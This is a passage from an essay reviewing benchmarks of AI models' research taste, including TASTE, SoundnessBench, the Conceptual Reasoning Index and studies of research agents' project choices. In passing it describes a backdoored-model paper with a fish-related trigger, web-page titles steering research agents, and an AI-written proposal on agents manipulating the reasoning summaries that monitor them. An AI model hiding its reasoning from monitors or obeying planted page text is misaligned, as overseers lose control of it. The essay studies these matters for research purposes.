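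Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that the models could not search the web. A team about to commit two people for four months would normally take longer. The test may therefore underestimate both groups, and nobody knows whether more time would widen or close the gap between them.

Another worry was that AI companies could use the benchmark to improve their models' taste in every kind of research, including work on making AI more capable. The designers doubted that the effect would be large. They argued that if progress on one hard-to-verify task carried over easily to others, models would already be much better at such tasks.

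### Other sources of right answers

*TastyBench* ranks papers by citations instead of opinions. It uses 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, and measures how quickly each one gained citations over its first 15 months. Models read short descriptions of two papers, without their results, and chose which project they would pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when told that only citations mattered.

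This also tests judging, and the designers consider citations a flawed standard. A paper may gain citations because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power. All 38 papers had been published, so the test cannot show whether a model would recognise a project that was going to fail. The designers also had no human scores for comparison. A further problem for alignment is that work gets more citations when many people can quickly build on it, and Wentworth complains that the field already has too much of that kind of work.

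*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures a narrower ability, judging whether a planned experiment could test its hypothesis at all. It uses 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the results removed. Where the conference's reviewers agreed on whether a paper was sound, their judgment served as the correct answer. On average, 12 models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. An agent that used such a model to screen its own ideas would waste a lot of time on experiments that could not support any conclusion.

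Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, down from 91.8%. The average of their accuracy on sound and on unsound proposals was about 59% with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones. The strict instructions mostly made the models reject more proposals, without making them better at telling good designs from bad. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6, whose average rose from about 63% to 69%, and GPT-5.4, which rejected every proposal.

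The conference's reviewers had read whole papers and might have marked one down for something that was not in the proposal. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The test concerns tactical taste, so a model could do well on it and still be unable to judge whether a sound experiment was worth doing.

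### Predicting the rest of a paper

An experiment posted online in August 2026 came closer to testing whether models can have ideas of their own. Its designers took four recent AI safety papers and removed everything except the main finding. Models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper, and Claude Opus 4.8 checked how many of the removed follow-up experiments they had proposed. The designers called this "autocompleting" safety research.

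Together, the tested models found all eight missing experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another. The second paper was about models trained on ordinary recipes mixed with recipes for poisonous fish. These models seemed harmless until a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the missing experiments connected this result to inoculation prompting, which means openly asking for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. None of the tested models made that connection. Results varied more between papers than between models, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Fable 5 on all four papers.

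Good ideas can receive a low score. For the recipe paper, one model suggested giving the trained system to somebody who did not know about the fish and seeing whether they could find the trigger. That seems a good experiment, but it counted as a miss because it was not in the paper. The test rewards a model for matching the researchers' choices, so a model with better taste than theirs would lose points. The test also gives the model the main finding, so it does not measure whether a model can find a problem in the first place.

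A reader soon noticed what looked like an obvious error. The designers had reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised one of the papers, but Haiku came out two months before that paper did. The designers had relied on asking each model whether it recognised the paper, and they accepted that Haiku had probably invented its answer. They then asked the models who wrote each paper, and no model could name any author of this one. The reader thought none of the four papers had been memorised, so the mistake did not undermine the main results. He was more concerned that there were so few papers and runs, and that the models might have done better with different instructions.

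### Judging arguments

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest results on hard-to-verify work. The index combines three tests. The first, worth 60% of the score, measures how closely a model agrees with an expert when rating objections to positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The second, worth 20%, measures whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model should never give two events a higher probability of happening together than it gives either one alone. The third, also worth 20%, consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, many of which involve an agent interacting with copies of itself.

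The index runs from 0 (guessing) to 100 (a perfect score). Because experts do not agree completely, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score about 85 on the ratings of arguments, which gives a ceiling of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Opus 5 scored 73.6, the highest of any model, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

On the same scale, where guessing scores 0, Opus 5 scores 2 on TASTE and the researchers score about 54. The same model is therefore quite good at judging arguments but barely better than guessing at judging proposals. One possible explanation is that a careful reader can often find the fault in a bad argument from the text alone. To judge a proposal, a reader also has to guess how an experiment will turn out and know what other people have already tried.

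The tests also differ in whose judgement they use. Emery Cooper, who studies conceptual questions, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score mostly shows that a model agrees with Cooper. Other researchers rated some of the same arguments independently, and they agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them, which makes it less likely that the ratings reflect only one person's taste. Judging arguments well could be useful in agent foundations, where people spend much of their time objecting to one another's definitions, but recognising a weak objection is very different from proposing a good definition.

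### Learning taste from journals

In March 2026, Gong, Li and Zhou at Tsinghua University tried training models on what a field had accepted in the past. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, they reduced each published management research article to a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it. They sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige and trained models on 4,479 examples to predict the tier from the pitch.

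They then tested the models on 120 new pitches, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model, which had only four billion weights, was right 59.2% of the time. Eleven leading models without this training averaged 31.1%. Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. About three of them rated each pitch, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. The method also worked in seven other social sciences, where the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

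The editors agreed barely more than chance would predict, as the TASTE researchers did before their discussions. But a journal's record combines thousands of individual decisions, and much of the noise in them cancels out. Low agreement is therefore weaker support for premise 1, since people in long-established fields also disagree about single proposals.

It is less clear that the models learned to recognise good research. Gong and colleagues say that a journal's tier is a stand-in for quality. Top journals may prefer certain topics or a certain style of theory, and a model could score well by learning those preferences. The pitches also came from finished articles, which authors usually rewrite to satisfy reviewers, so the text may already have reflected some of the journal's influence. The editors, unlike the models, had not been trained on thousands of labelled examples.

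Kuhn first came to the idea of a paradigm through disagreements among social scientists, yet a model can learn from social scientists' publishing records. This method can therefore work in a field without a paradigm, but it requires institutions that have sorted a large amount of work fairly consistently for years.

Alignment has little data of this kind. TASTE draws on 93 proposals, about a fiftieth of the number of examples Gong and colleagues used for management. Grants, conference decisions and votes on forum posts would provide more, but they come from groups that value different things. If Holtman is right, a model trained on forum votes would score posts about the lack of a paradigm highly. A model trained on grants would score problems that are easy to work on above more important ones, if Wentworth is right.

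One could still build such a model, and it might help predict what a particular funder or group of mentors would say. That may be enough for an editor who wants to know what the field will value. An alignment team, however, needs to know which problems will matter for systems that nobody has built. Past decisions contain that information only if the people who made them were right, and nobody can tell yet whether most of those decisions were.

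### Many agents with the same favourite project

All these tests have a model judge one or two ideas or suggest follow-ups to a given finding. They can't detect a problem that arises when models choose projects from a whole field, which is that a thousand copies of one model may all choose the same project. A thousand people who each picked the project they thought best would spread out, because they have different knowledge and tastes.

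Averroes Labs, a research group, tested this by having 120 AI agents each choose their own AI safety project. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that their choices were as crowded as if the agents had divided themselves evenly among about 60 projects. At that level of crowding, any two agents would have about a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same project, so about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs would be duplicating each other's work.

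*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* looks at the same question across AI and machine learning. It compares 37,802 ideas that six models produced using four agent systems with papers that people wrote in the same research areas, and finds that the agents explore less widely.

Averroes Labs tried a weighted lottery as a remedy. An agent divides the field into five to ten options, lists a few example projects under each, and weights each option by how promising it looks. It then draws one option with a random number generator, divides that option in the same way, and continues until it reaches a single question it could test. An option with a weight of 0.4 has a 40% chance of being drawn, and one with a weight of 0.25 still has a reasonable chance.

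With the lottery, the agents' choices were as spread out as an even split over about 890 projects. That much spread would reduce the 119 duplicating pairs to about eight. When agents listed options and then took their favourite, their choices were not clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help.

A lottery spreads agents across projects almost by design. Its effect on the quality of the projects matters more, but Averroes Labs could not measure it. The group thinks giving up an agent's first choice is usually worthwhile in a field with many agents, because that is the project others are most likely to have taken already. This is plausible if the lottery's weights are sensible, but the weights are judgements about which problems are promising, and the results from TASTE suggest that models are not very good at making them. If every copy of a model undervalues the same important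 problem, few agents will draw it.

Fantl also tested whether agents would use the method if they came across it online. In about 5,300 trials, the group put a link to a letter describing the lottery among an agent's search results. The letter's title made the largest difference. When the title was about drawing a project at random, 4 of 20 GPT-6 Astra agents followed the method. When the title was about how to pick a good project while many other agents are also picking, 15 of 16 did, with the rest of the letter unchanged. It was much harder to get agents to read the letter when they were reviewing the literature on a subject, and none of the 221 OpenAI agents doing this opened it.

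This shows that agents can be persuaded to choose differently, which is useful if the advice is good. But if the title of a web page can change how an agent selects its research, anyone who writes a suitable title could steer the agent.

### Proposals that AI systems wrote

None of these studies shows an AI system originating a formulation that alignment researchers then adopted. Most of them could not have shown it, because people supplied the proposals, the question or the finding. TASTE includes 135 proposals by a model, but most of the questions behind them came from projects that people had already formulated. One of the filters also favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which Baig and colleagues thought made the proposals better but less original.

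They did try something closer in December 2025. An AI system wrote 40 proposals on AI control, and the researchers picked the two they liked best, made small style changes and entered them in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The selectors did not know that an AI system had written them, and nobody noticed. Out of 74 proposals, one came 37th and the other last.

In a common way of supervising AI agents, one model summarises the agent's reasoning for a human reader. The proposal in 37th place was to investigate whether the agent could manipulate this summary to hide what it was doing. The proposal in last place was to try many changes to the format of a model's reasoning, and to use existing benchmarks to see which ones made the reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

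A place in the middle of a list written mostly by professional researchers is a respectable result, and Baig and colleagues took it as some evidence that models can produce good proposals. They also thought it partly reflected how little time the selectors had. People chose which two of the 40 proposals reached the meeting, and both were new projects within lines of work that people had already defined. Neither formulated the problem in a new way, whereas Burns and colleagues did so by using a small model in place of a human supervisor.
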